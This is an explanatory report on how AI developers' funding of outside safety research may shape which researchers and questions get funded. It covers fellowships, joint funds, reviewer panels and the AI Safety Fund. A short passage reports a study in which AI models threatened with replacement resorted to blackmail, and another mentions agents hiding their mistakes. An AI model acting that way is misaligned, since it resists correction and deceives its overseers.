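# Donor influence over recipients and agendas in industry-funded AI safety research

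## What is industry-funded AI safety research, and where can a funder influence it?

Industry-funded AI safety research is work on the risks of artificial intelligence by outside researchers, funded wholly or partly by AI developers. Developers are companies that build and release advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Recipients of their funding include university groups, non-profit laboratories and early-career researchers on fellowships.

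Safety researchers study how AI systems could do serious harm and try to make that harm less likely. Some test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Others work on alignment. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term to mean building AI that does what people intend and stays under their oversight.

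Some funding is hard to classify under this definition. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies listing their shares. This support falls outside the definition because it doesn't come from a developer, though a donor whose fortune rises with a developer's share price has some of the same interests as the developer. The OpenAI Foundation is a closer case. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor (2026), expected it to spend at least $1 billion over a year, using resources made available by OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Independent testing and basic safety research are one item among several causes, and Taylor gave no separate figure for them.

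### Developers' mixed interests

A developer has commercial reasons to want good safety research. It improves the product. A fellow on Anthropic's programme for outside researchers worked out how to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks, and the company made the method a key part of its protections. Safety research can also help prevent expensive accidents. Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic has told investors the losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

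OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives two reasons for developers to pay outside researchers as well as employing their own safety researchers: developers have no particular advantage in much theoretical and exploratory work, and somebody should pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

The same findings can hurt the company that paid for them. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share listing, in which American law requires a company to tell investors what might go wrong. The company warned that regulators have used its safety disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less open competitors face, and that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage the business. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes both passages. Lawyers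 write these sections to head off lawsuits and tend to include every risk they can think of, so the passages are good evidence that Anthropic has an incentive to avoid damaging findings, but they don't show that it acts on that incentive. Liability adds to the incentive, because once a study has documented a fault, a later plaintiff can argue that the company knew about it.

Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO prospectus that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A company in that position benefits from learning that a model needs three more months of work before release, but the delay is expensive.

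Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, explain why an industry might care about research at such an early stage. Before regulators adopt a rule that cuts into profits, they usually need evidence that a problem exists, that it is linked to the product, and that a remedy works at a bearable cost. A company that slows any of these steps delays the rule. Their cases come from tobacco, asbestos and, above all, social media. They expect AI companies to behave similarly, but they did not measure anything in AI safety.

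Research funded by AI developers sometimes produces results that are awkward for the funder. Anthropic's fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies, gave them control of email and threatened them with replacement, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has not hidden the study. It now cites the work when recruiting new fellows, and Mills found behaviour resembling blackmail among the risks listed in the company's prospectus. But the study found the fault in other developers' models too, which probably made it less damaging to publish than a fault found only in Anthropic's.

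### The forms the money takes

A gift funds research with no contractual deliverable, and the giver usually has no claim on the results. The giver's influence lies in choosing whom to fund and whether to fund them again. A sponsored research agreement is a contract that pays for a defined project and may give the funder rights over results and publication. Grants fall between the two. The funder accepts a written proposal and expects the work to follow it, but conditions vary so much that knowing the money is a grant is not enough to judge the funder's influence.

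Credits are an allowance to use a company's models or computers, given in place of money. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models (training existing models further). Researchers can spend credits only on the funder's product and under its terms of service, so they need a project that the product can run. Many of the company's suggested topics concern what happens when people fine-tune models whose weights anyone can download, which are good questions but also the ones a fine-tuning service is best placed to answer.

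A company that gives credits can let someone else choose the recipients. Anthropic has committed C$10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research in general, largely as credits, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. At one of them, a scientific review panel awards the credits, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T Data Sciences Institute to lead initiative*.

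In a fellowship, the funder pays for a researcher's time, usually for a few months, and often provides a mentor from its own staff. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship in April that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. It provides a stipend, computing and mentors, and OpenAI expects fellows to produce a substantial output such as a paper or a dataset. The formal terms of a fellowship may bind a researcher less than a sponsored agreement does, but the funder's employee talks with the researcher every week.

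Finally, several funders can pool their money in a joint fund, so that none decides alone. How much this reduces a developer's influence depends on who the other funders are. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund supported by four developers and several philanthropies and managed by the Forum, an industry body that the same four developers founded. Pooling money among competitors reduces any one company's influence, but it does much less to limit the influence of an interest they all share, such as avoiding costly regulation. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a larger fund that a government body runs, with developers among the contributors. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces a third arrangement, a joint call by one developer, philanthropies and a British government research agency.

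The table lists programmes active in 2025 and 2026. It includes OpenAI's funding for research on children and AI, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. It excludes the Canadian credits because they are not specifically for safety.

| Funder | Form | Size |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI with other governments, philanthropies and developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (the Alignment Project) | Joint fund | Over £27 million |
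| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies, through the Frontier Model Forum (the AI Safety Fund) | Joint fund | Over $10 million |
| Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Joint call for grants | Up to $10 million |
| OpenAI (children's safety) | Support for a research network | $2 million |
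| Thinking Machines | Credits | Up to $50,000 a grant |
| Anthropic | Fellowship | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| OpenAI | Fellowship | No total announced |

### One project, six stages

In a hypothetical project, a university group studies whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, hide their mistakes from the people supervising them. The work requires heavy model use and an engineer's salary, and the findings will probably embarrass someone. A developer's money could influence the project at six stages: choice of topics, choice of recipients, help during the work, publication, funding renewal and the researchers' later careers.

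The group begins with a call for proposals, a funder's public invitation to apply, which lists the topics and criteria it will fund. Writing that list is a form of agenda setting, which means influencing which questions people study, as distinct from what answers they find. All four priority areas in Google DeepMind's call concern many agents interacting, so the group might recast its study as one about agents covering up for each other, even though nobody has asked it to. Some lists are less restrictive. Thinking Machines calls its own "non-exhaustive on purpose" and invites other ideas. A more cynical funder could use its list to divert attention from a problem, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial distraction". One of their examples is Coca-Cola's funding of research on inactivity as a cause of obesity, which may be sound work but still draws attention away from sugar.

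A funder can also influence which applications are selected. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI. With about thirteen applications per award, any funder will reject competent people, and a slight preference for one school of thought may not be visible in any single decision. A group could be rejected because its plan was weak or because a reviewer at an AI developer disliked the study's direction, and the rejection letter would look the same. Nothing suggests that the Alignment Project rejected anyone for the second reason.

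Funders can help applicants before making an award. The Alignment Project's shortlisted applicants worked with UK AISI's team on their plans, their budgets and their account of how the research would make a difference before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Once a project is running, a funder can supply or withhold computing, models, data and advice. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 over the four months, and fellows choose from ideas pitched by its mentors. OpenAI's fellows get credits and mentors but no access to internal systems. On those terms, the group could test how released agents behave but could not examine the company's training that made them behave that way. An adviser on the funder's staff might also suggest, in good faith, a narrower definition of "mistake" that halves the number the study reports.

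Suppose the study finds that the agents do hide their mistakes. The contract may give the funder pre-publication review, a right to see the manuscript before release in order to comment on it, delay it or approve it. An approval right means the group may not publish until the funder agrees. By contrast, teams working with OpenAI's child-safety money keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative or inconclusive findings, EconoTimes reported. Even a funder with no rights over the text can choose which papers to publicise, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe industries publicising independent research that happened to suit them.

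A research group needs new funding when its grant runs out. The Alignment Project has closed to applications, and UK AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend what remains of the AI Safety Fund on narrowly defined projects. The group will therefore have to look elsewhere, and it may well end up applying to the same companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic each contribute to both funds and also run fellowships. A displeased funder can decline the next application without making any threat, and a researcher who expects that may soften their wording in advance.

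The project's engineer may want a job at a developer. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full time. That is a good result for a training scheme, but it also means that many fellows do their research where a future employer can see it. Researchers who stay in universities go on to review papers and edit journals. Drawing on other fields, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a funder's early choices spread in this way, as the people it backed publish more, win promotion and become gatekeepers. Journals deal with this mainly through disclosure. A disclosable tie is funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that a journal's rules require authors to report it.

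### What counts as influence

A funder may have done none of these things, even if it could have done all of them. Influence is the difference between what researchers studied, found or said and what they would have without the money. The evidence in this field is so hard to interpret because nobody can observe what researchers would have done without the money.

The definition also covers influence that involves no wrongdoing. OpenAI says that its grant of about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project does not influence how the fund selects projects, and only lets it support more of those that reviewers had already vetted. Even if this is true, the grant influences how much research exists. The fund's average award is roughly £450,000, so OpenAI's money pays for about a dozen projects that might not otherwise have happened. Few people would object to that, because the worry is about influence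 over the direction of research.

A funder can influence research through selection, by picking people or projects that would have suited it anyway, or through steering, when its funding changes what a researcher studies, finds or says. Selection occurs when, for example, a developer funds a researcher who already believes that reading an agent's written reasoning is the best way to catch it misbehaving, and she goes on saying so. If the developer also funds a colleague who doubts this, it steers him if he changes his mind because of the tools, the advice and the hope of a second grant.

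The two researchers might publish nearly identical papers, and both might be sincere, but selection can still do harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for an industry that funds only scientists with favourable views and methods and then leaves them alone. A whole field can tilt in the industry's favour this way without anyone in it changing their mind. Steering and selection also need different remedies. A university that refuses to grant funders approval rights protects its researchers against one kind of steering, but not against selection, which depends on who picks the recipients.

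## Who chooses the projects, and what changes when company employees do?

How much control a developer has over selection depends on who reads the proposals, and funders of AI safety research publish little about that.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, is a useful comparison. Committees of working scientists score its grant applications. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) describes how these committees worked between 1992 and 2005. The names of standing members were public, and applicants usually knew who most of their reviewers would be. Reviewers who were an applicant's coauthor, colleague or former adviser had to recuse themselves from both the discussion and the vote. The NIH kept scores private and destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting. Since even a careful funder may keep scores private, whether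 it names reviewers and requires recusals is a better test of openness than whether it publishes scores.

### Four ways to choose

In the simplest arrangement, a developer decides alone, so it is clear who made the choice. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own fellows, OpenAI picked the winners of its earlier Superalignment Fast Grants, and Thinking Machines awards its credits at its "sole discretion". Under such terms, rejected applicants have no right to learn who read their proposal, how it scored, or whether reviewers with a stake in the result recused themselves.

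A developer can also pay an outside administrator to choose the projects, which is how the AI Safety Fund began. The administrator may back people the developer would not have chosen, but the developer is still its client.

Several funders may judge proposals together, as in Google DeepMind's call with philanthropies and a British government agency. The voting rule then matters more than the list of partners, because a developer with one vote in five can be outvoted unless it also has a veto. Applicants can't learn the voting rule from the partners' names, nor can they learn who scores the proposals or who recuses themselves.

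Finally, a public body can take developers' money and still choose the projects itself, as UK AISI does with the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two stages of selection and the criteria for the first. UK AISI judged every submission on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then sent shortlisted applicants' full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It did not name those reviewers, publish scores or list recusals when it announced the awards. It has named expert advisers who guide the fund's direction, including Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, neither of whom works for a developer.

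OpenAI's $7.5 million makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI's assurance that this money doesn't influence selection is easier to believe than most such promises, since the grant came after the expert review. If a fund ranks its proposals and funds them in order until the money runs out, a late donor has no say in which proposals come next. The NIH does almost exactly this, and Li found that it departed from the order of scores for less than 4% of applications. Without a published ranking from UK AISI, however, outsiders can't check that the extra awards went to the next proposals in line. The assurance also comes from the donor, not from the body that chose the projects.

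Funders can name their reviewers even in a field this small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nine of the twelve people who evaluated grants that year for Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who also gave to the AI Safety Fund. Each evaluator decided individually whether to be named, and the other three chose to stay anonymous. There are decent reasons for anonymity, since a reviewer may meet the people they rejected at the next conference, but most of Tallinn's evaluators were still willing to be named.

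### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, part of it from Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund would help the companies keep a promise they had made at the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in AI systems. Its main purpose was to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities.

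The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy, was to run the fund with support from an advisory committee that would include independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. The Forum called the administration independent, although company staff had a role from the beginning. The Forum did not name the committee's members, say what proportion came from companies or explain whether they would advise on individual awards.

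The AI Safety Fund's first round had no open competition. In an update in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), Meridian announced that the money would go to "solicited grantees", meaning people the fund had approached. All of them had to study models already in use. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the round at $4 million for 12 recipients. The most important decision in such a round is whom to invite, and neither Meridian nor the Forum identified who made it.

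Meridian opened the second round to all comers. In November 2024 it issued a call on biosecurity, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), with grants of up to $600,000 for projects lasting no more than a year. The call lists eight criteria:

- impact
- feasibility
- relevance
- plans for peer review
- technical qualifications
- ethics
- equity
- accessibility

The first call does not weight its criteria or name the evaluators. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. Meridian promised that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that critics of those funders could still win awards. It repeated the criteria and the promise a month later in a second call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents.

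Applications closed in January 2025. On 12 May Meridian Institute (2025), the contractor the fund had relied on for its independence, announced that it was closing (the Forum dates the announcement to June). It blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for American non-profits. Meridian ran out of money, and nothing suggests that the developers pushed it out.

The Frontier Model Forum took over management of the AI Safety Fund. In a notice on its old website, which survives in a third-party copy, the fund praised the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". Months earlier, the fund had been assuring applicants that it was independent of several of the same companies.

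The closeness is a matter of constitution. Member companies pay for the Forum through their fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, which adds that the Forum does not lobby. The annual report lists six board members:

| Board member | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole Foster | Amazon Web Services | Director, Global AI/ML |
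| Michael Sellitto | Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Owen Larter | Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Polina Zvyagina | Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Sasha Baker | OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

The philanthropies that helped pay for the fund have no seat on the board. At least four of the board's six members work in policy or public affairs, so they would more readily bring a company's view of regulation to a grant decision than a laboratory's view of research methods. It is not publicly known whether the board took part in any grant decision.

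In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants, worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* attributes the choice to "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or report scores or recusals. The annual report states that the Forum itself awarded this round, in November. However, the application deadline was more than three months before Meridian announced that it was closing, so Meridian's evaluators may have scored some or all of the proposals first. Alternatively, the Forum's staff or experts from its member companies may have done the scoring. Applicants were promised independence from the funders, but they can't tell from the public record whether the funders' employees judged their proposals.

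The winners do not appear to have been chosen to spare the developers embarrassment. Faculty AI will automate attempts to get dangerous biological help from models, and the University of Illinois will study the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer. Two of the winners, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had already built tests of biological risk with the fund's money. SecureBio's test uses 322 questions to measure whether a model can help someone fix a failing virus experiment, and a high score is not good publicity for the model's maker.

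Even so, a list of funded projects is poor evidence of how they were chosen. The rejected proposals would reveal far more, but about 90 of them remain private. The Forum now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. The two rounds used about $9.2 million, and the Forum will also choose the projects for the rest.

### The case for company reviewers, and against

The best argument for putting a developer's employees on a panel is that they know things outsiders don't. If a university group proposes a way to catch AI agents that hide their mistakes, an employee may know that the company tried the method last year and it failed, or that the next model will make the test too easy. The AI Safety Fund's second round took about ten months from the closing date to the awards, and an insider could have spotted which proposals had become outdated in that time. Employees can also judge whether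 a developer would really adopt a safeguard, which matters because the fund counted practical use as part of a proposal's impact.

Confidentiality weakens this argument. An employee who isn't allowed to discuss unreleased work can only tell the panel that an idea won't succeed and ask the others to trust that judgment. The other panelists can't tell whether the objection is well informed or merely convenient.

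Reviewing proposals also shows company employees other people's ideas before they are published. A developer with plenty of computing power could finish a proposed project before the applicant does. If the proposal is to test the developer's own model, the company learns which weakness outsiders plan to look for and can prepare the model for that test. University reviewers may also be tempted to use an applicant's idea, but few could act on it as fast. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants for permission before sharing their proposals with other philanthropists, and applicants might well want the same choice about reviewers from a rival or from the company under study.

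Employees' tastes can also affect which projects they choose. An employee who has spent three years on one approach to safety probably believes in it, and will tend to find proposals that use it more interesting. This can happen without any cynicism on the employee's part or instruction from the employer. Li quotes an NIH reviewer, who might have specialised in neurotoxicology, explaining the attitude: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

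### What happened at the NIH

Reviewers who are close to a subject may know more about it, which should help them tell good proposals from bad ones in their own area. They may also favour that area, which should lead them to rate all its proposals more generously, whatever their quality. Li tried to measure both effects in 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so merit would look like favour in a raw comparison. The committees had on average 17 permanent members and 13 temporary ones. The two groups had similar records as scientists, but the permanent members did most of the initial assessments and so had more influence. To separate favour from merit, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited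 by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

She also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected proposals, so she counted later citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

Li found both effects. Each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, against an average of 21.4%. After accounting for proposal quality, about 0.5 points remained, which Li attributes to bias. An applicant would gain as much from a proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better in quality. But committees' decisions also tracked quality over 50% more closely when a permanent member was close to the applicant, and weak proposals did worse in front of reviewers who knew the subject.

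Li then simulated how the committees would have decided if they had treated these applicants as strangers. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of reviewers' knowledge "weakly dominate" the harm from their favouritism. In an interview for the American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also warned that a field which looks like a club may put off newcomers, a loss that citation counts would not show.

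Reviewers don't always favor proposals close to their own expertise. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied how a proposal's score relates to its intellectual distance from the reviewer, and *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites evidence from an experiment with blinded review that closer reviewers were harsher. Specialists may see more flaws, or may be hard on competitors. A developer's employee might also mark down a proposal in their own area because it repeats work the company has already done. The direction of the bias has to be measured for each panel.

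Li's results may not fully carry over to AI companies. The NIH had already removed reviewers with personal and institutional ties, so she measured only the effect of shared intellectual interests. An employee who judges a study of their own company's product has a much more direct conflict, which the NIH's rules would probably exclude. Citations are also an awkward measure here, because a study that documents a fault in one product might matter a great deal to a regulator but attract few citations.

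In Li's theoretical model, a committee wants to fund a proposal only if its expected quality is above some bar, *U*. A reviewer with a bias *B* towards the proposal will recommend it whenever its expected quality is above *U* − *B*, so a committee that follows the advice will fund proposals between *U* − *B* and *U* that it should have rejected. When *B* is small, the committee still does better by listening, because the reviewer's knowledge makes up for the occasional mistake. Once *B* passes a certain size, the committee should ignore the reviewer.

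This works because the committee itself is unbiased. If the people who make the final decision share the reviewer's preference, nobody will discount the advice. Li's evidence therefore supports having a few company experts advise a panel that doesn't depend on them, much more than it supports a fund in which the companies' own body makes the awards.

### How much a small preference can do

A worked example with illustrative figures shows why a mild preference deserves attention. Nobody has measured how strong such a preference is among reviewers of AI safety research.

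Suppose that half of the proposals are congenial to the funder's way of thinking and half aren't, and that the two halves are equally good. Fair reviewers would give both halves the same bell curve of scores. Now suppose that reviewers add 0.3 standard deviations to the score of every congenial proposal. This increase is small enough to escape notice, since it would lift a proposal from the middle of the ranking to about the 62nd percentile.

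If the fund accepts half of all proposals, congenial ones win about 56% of the awards. If it accepts only 10%, they win about 63%, and a congenial proposal then has a 12.6% chance of success, compared with 7.4% for an equally good rival. The preference matters more in a tight competition because few proposals come near the cutoff, and a small boost pushes a larger share of them past it.

| Added to congenial proposals (standard deviations) | Congenial share of awards, 50% accepted | Congenial share of awards, 10% accepted |
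|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% |

The AI Safety Fund's second round made 11 awards from over 100 proposals, which puts it close to the right-hand column. The Alignment Project chose in two stages, and the same preference would have had more effect in the first. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and a push of 0.3 at that stage would make roughly 62% of the shortlisted applications congenial. About six in ten shortlisted applications then won funding, and the same push at the second stage alone would give congenial proposals about 55% of the awards.

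Early sifting also tends to be quick. UK AISI's published timetable for the Alignment Project allowed one week between the application deadline and the first-stage results, and the fund went on to receive more than 800 applications. UK AISI did that sifting itself, and there is no sign that it favoured anyone. But a fund that wants to limit company influence should worry at least as much about who draws up the shortlist as about who sits on the final panel.

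A preference of 0.3 standard deviations is large compared with the effect Li found, which was half a percentage point, or roughly 0.02 standard deviations. But she measured the effect of giving one sympathetic reviewer more weight on a committee of about 30, and a small panel dilutes each member's preferences far less. If three reviewers average their scores and one is an employee with a preference of 0.3, the average moves by 0.1, and congenial proposals get about 54% of the awards when the fund accepts 10%. If all three work for companies with the same interest, the average moves by the full 0.3 and the share returns to 63%.

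A fund could measure this preference without publishing anyone's scores. Where employees and outsiders have read the same proposals, it could compare how much higher each group marked congenial work, on average, than other work. If the gap is larger for employees, the fund would still have to work out how much of the difference comes from favouritism and how much from knowledge the outsiders lacked. It could do this as Li did, by waiting to see how the research turned out.

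## Do companies decide which safety questions outsiders study?

Even fair reviewers can only choose among the proposals they receive. Weeks or months before the review, researchers read the call for proposals and decide whether to apply and with which idea. A funder can therefore use the call to set an agenda without rejecting anyone, and success rates omit the studies that researchers dropped because they didn't match the call.

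A funder's list of topics influences what applicants propose even when the funder describes the topics as examples, because an applicant choosing between two ideas will probably pick the one on the list. If the funder also judges proposals on how well they fit its agenda, applicants have a stronger reason to stay close to it, and if the funder excludes certain topics, they have no choice. Grant size also limits what they can study. A grant of $50,000 pays for a few months of one person's work but not for following a thousand people for five years, so a funder that offers only small grants rules out the longer study without explicitly excluding it.

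Credits restrict researchers even more. Thinking Machines' credits can't pay an interviewer or a nurse, so they are little use for studying how chatbots affect their users. Within that limit, the topics the company suggests aren't especially comfortable for it. One is to estimate the worst a determined attacker could do with a model whose weights are public, and the company had recently released two such models.

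### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the company's computing over four years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. That December the company and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered outsiders $10 million to work on the same problem. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists awards of $100,000 to $2 million for university groups, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research.

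OpenAI said it was particularly interested in three research directions:

- weak-to-strong generalization, or what a strong model learns when a weaker supervisor trains it
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might lead to an AI lie detector
- scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people check the work of other AI

It also named several others, including honesty and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and left the list open.

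The first direction came from the team's own work. Its first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, used GPT-2 and GPT-4 to imitate people supervising something smarter than themselves, according to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*. OpenAI was also working on scalable oversight. Its researchers built AI critics that find bugs in code, and in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) they thanked the superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, for their "vision of superalignment".

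This closeness is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because a team that believes it has found the most important questions will work on them and fund others to do the same. Researchers at universities and other companies were already studying interpretability, so many applicants would have proposed it anyway. Weak-to-strong generalization is a more likely case of agenda setting, because the team had only just published its version of the problem. Comparing how many funded and rejected applicants later studied it would be a good test, but nobody appears to have done this.

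The description of the problem may have narrowed the range of proposals more than the list did. OpenAI told applicants that alignment was "a solvable machine learning problem". Someone who thinks the main danger is competition between companies, or that nobody should build such systems because nobody could control them, would have had little to propose. OpenAI also sought people who had never worked on alignment. Recruiting newcomers is a sensible way to enlarge a small field, but they have no research programme of their own and are probably the most likely to adopt the funder's.

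On paper, almost all of OpenAI's influence came before the research began, because the company asked for little once it had made an award. According to its guidance for applicants, grantees had to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI planned to invite them to a Slack workspace and office hours with its researchers. It also hoped to give students their computing money directly, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it.

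Applications closed on 18 February 2024. In May, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team still had about 25 members at the time and that the company had never kept its promise on computing power. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Fortune reported that several more researchers had left by August, including Collin Burns, who had helped set up the grants.

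OpenAI had promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline, so it had probably picked the winners before the team broke up. It had hoped to continue the student fellowship after the first year, but no second round appears to have followed. Nothing suggests that existing grantees lost their money, but they did lose many of the people at OpenAI who cared most about their topic. A company can change its priorities much faster than a researcher can change specialism, and a student who had just begun a doctorate on weak-to-strong generalization would have had four or five years left. The Next Web reported that when journalists later asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." That remark doesn't establish OpenAI's research policy, and the company has funded a good deal of alignment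 work since.

### The multi-agent call

Google DeepMind and its partners set out a far more detailed agenda in their June 2026 call, worth up to $10 million. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three recent papers, each from one of the funders, inspired the call. Google DeepMind's paper considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems. A paper from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency proposes infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's own report warns of failures that only groups of agents can produce, such as collusion.

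Only one of the three papers came from a developer. The call also cites work going back to 1986, much of it by people with no connection to these funders. The subject therefore existed before Google DeepMind and its partners chose it over other safety problems.

Applicants to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* can work on realistic test environments, the behaviour of groups of agents, the infrastructure agents use to identify and trust each other, or ways of overseeing agents. Schmidt Sciences calls the detailed questions under these headings "guidance" and welcomes proposals that serve the same goals in other ways.

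The funders list eight criteria for judging proposals, starting with fit with the research agenda. They intend to judge proposals "holistically" and give no weights, so the order may mean nothing. But fit would matter even if it counted no more than the other criteria. Suppose a panel scored proposals out of five on each of the seven general criteria (the eighth covers whatever an individual funder wants to add) and added the scores. To tie with a proposal that got 5 for fit, one that got 2 would need an average of half a point more on each of the other six criteria, which would be hard in a close competition.

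The ten exclusions are stricter. Most of them only define the call's scope. A call about many agents has to leave out the safety of single agents, and other funds pay for that work. But the funders also exclude technical work on inequality in who can deploy powerful agents and on the concentration of power. They acknowledge that this topic is related but call it "a distinct agenda". A company with some of the most powerful agents has an obvious interest in this topic.

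The funders also exclude work without a technical element and research that focuses on advocating a specific policy or law. Bans on lobbying are routine because American tax law restricts the use of charitable money for it, but the exclusion of policy advocacy goes further. A group could use the money to show that trading agents collude to raise prices, but it couldn't focus the project on arguing for a law against such collusion.

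A less obvious restriction concerns infrastructure. The funders want researchers to test and strengthen the systems that agents already use to communicate, and they consider attempts to replace "increasingly entrenched incumbents" less likely to succeed. Their example of an existing system is A2A, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. This is reasonable, because a widely used protocol is hard to displace, and researchers who attack A2A may well find embarrassing flaws in it. But researchers who think Google's design is fundamentally wrong will find it harder to get money for an alternative.

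None of this shows which funder wanted what. The five issued the call together, Schmidt Sciences manages it, and philanthropies alone might have drawn the same boundaries. The awards will be better evidence, particularly if some go to projects that find fault with Google's products. The funders planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026 but don't appear to have announced any awards by early December. Whichever funder pays for a project can add its own "limitations or guidance" to the award, and Schmidt Sciences funds long projects one year at a time.

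### OpenAI's grants on AI and mental health

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, with $5,000 to $100,000 for each project (OpenAI, 2025). The money came from OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company, and a panel of "internal researchers and experts" chose the projects. Applicants had until 19 December, which favoured people who already had a study planned, since research on vulnerable people usually needs approval from an ethics board.

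OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) suggests nine topics, including how people in different cultures express distress, whether a model's safeguards recognise slang, and how chatbots should talk to someone who is grieving. The company asked for datasets, scoring guides and other results that could inform its own safety work. Such results would be useful, but none of the nine topics covers how often chatbots make people's condition worse. OpenAI did say that it wanted research on risks as well as benefits and that applicants could go beyond the list, so they could still propose to study that question.

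In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) called OpenAI's grant programme "grantwashing", by which they mean that a company commits a small sum to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the information and resources it needs. Both study technology and its effects on people, at Cornell and the University of California, Riverside. They pointed out that OpenAI announced the grants a week after its lawyers denied in court that the company was to blame for a teenager's suicide. In their view, the programme harms science whether or not OpenAI's leaders intended it to.

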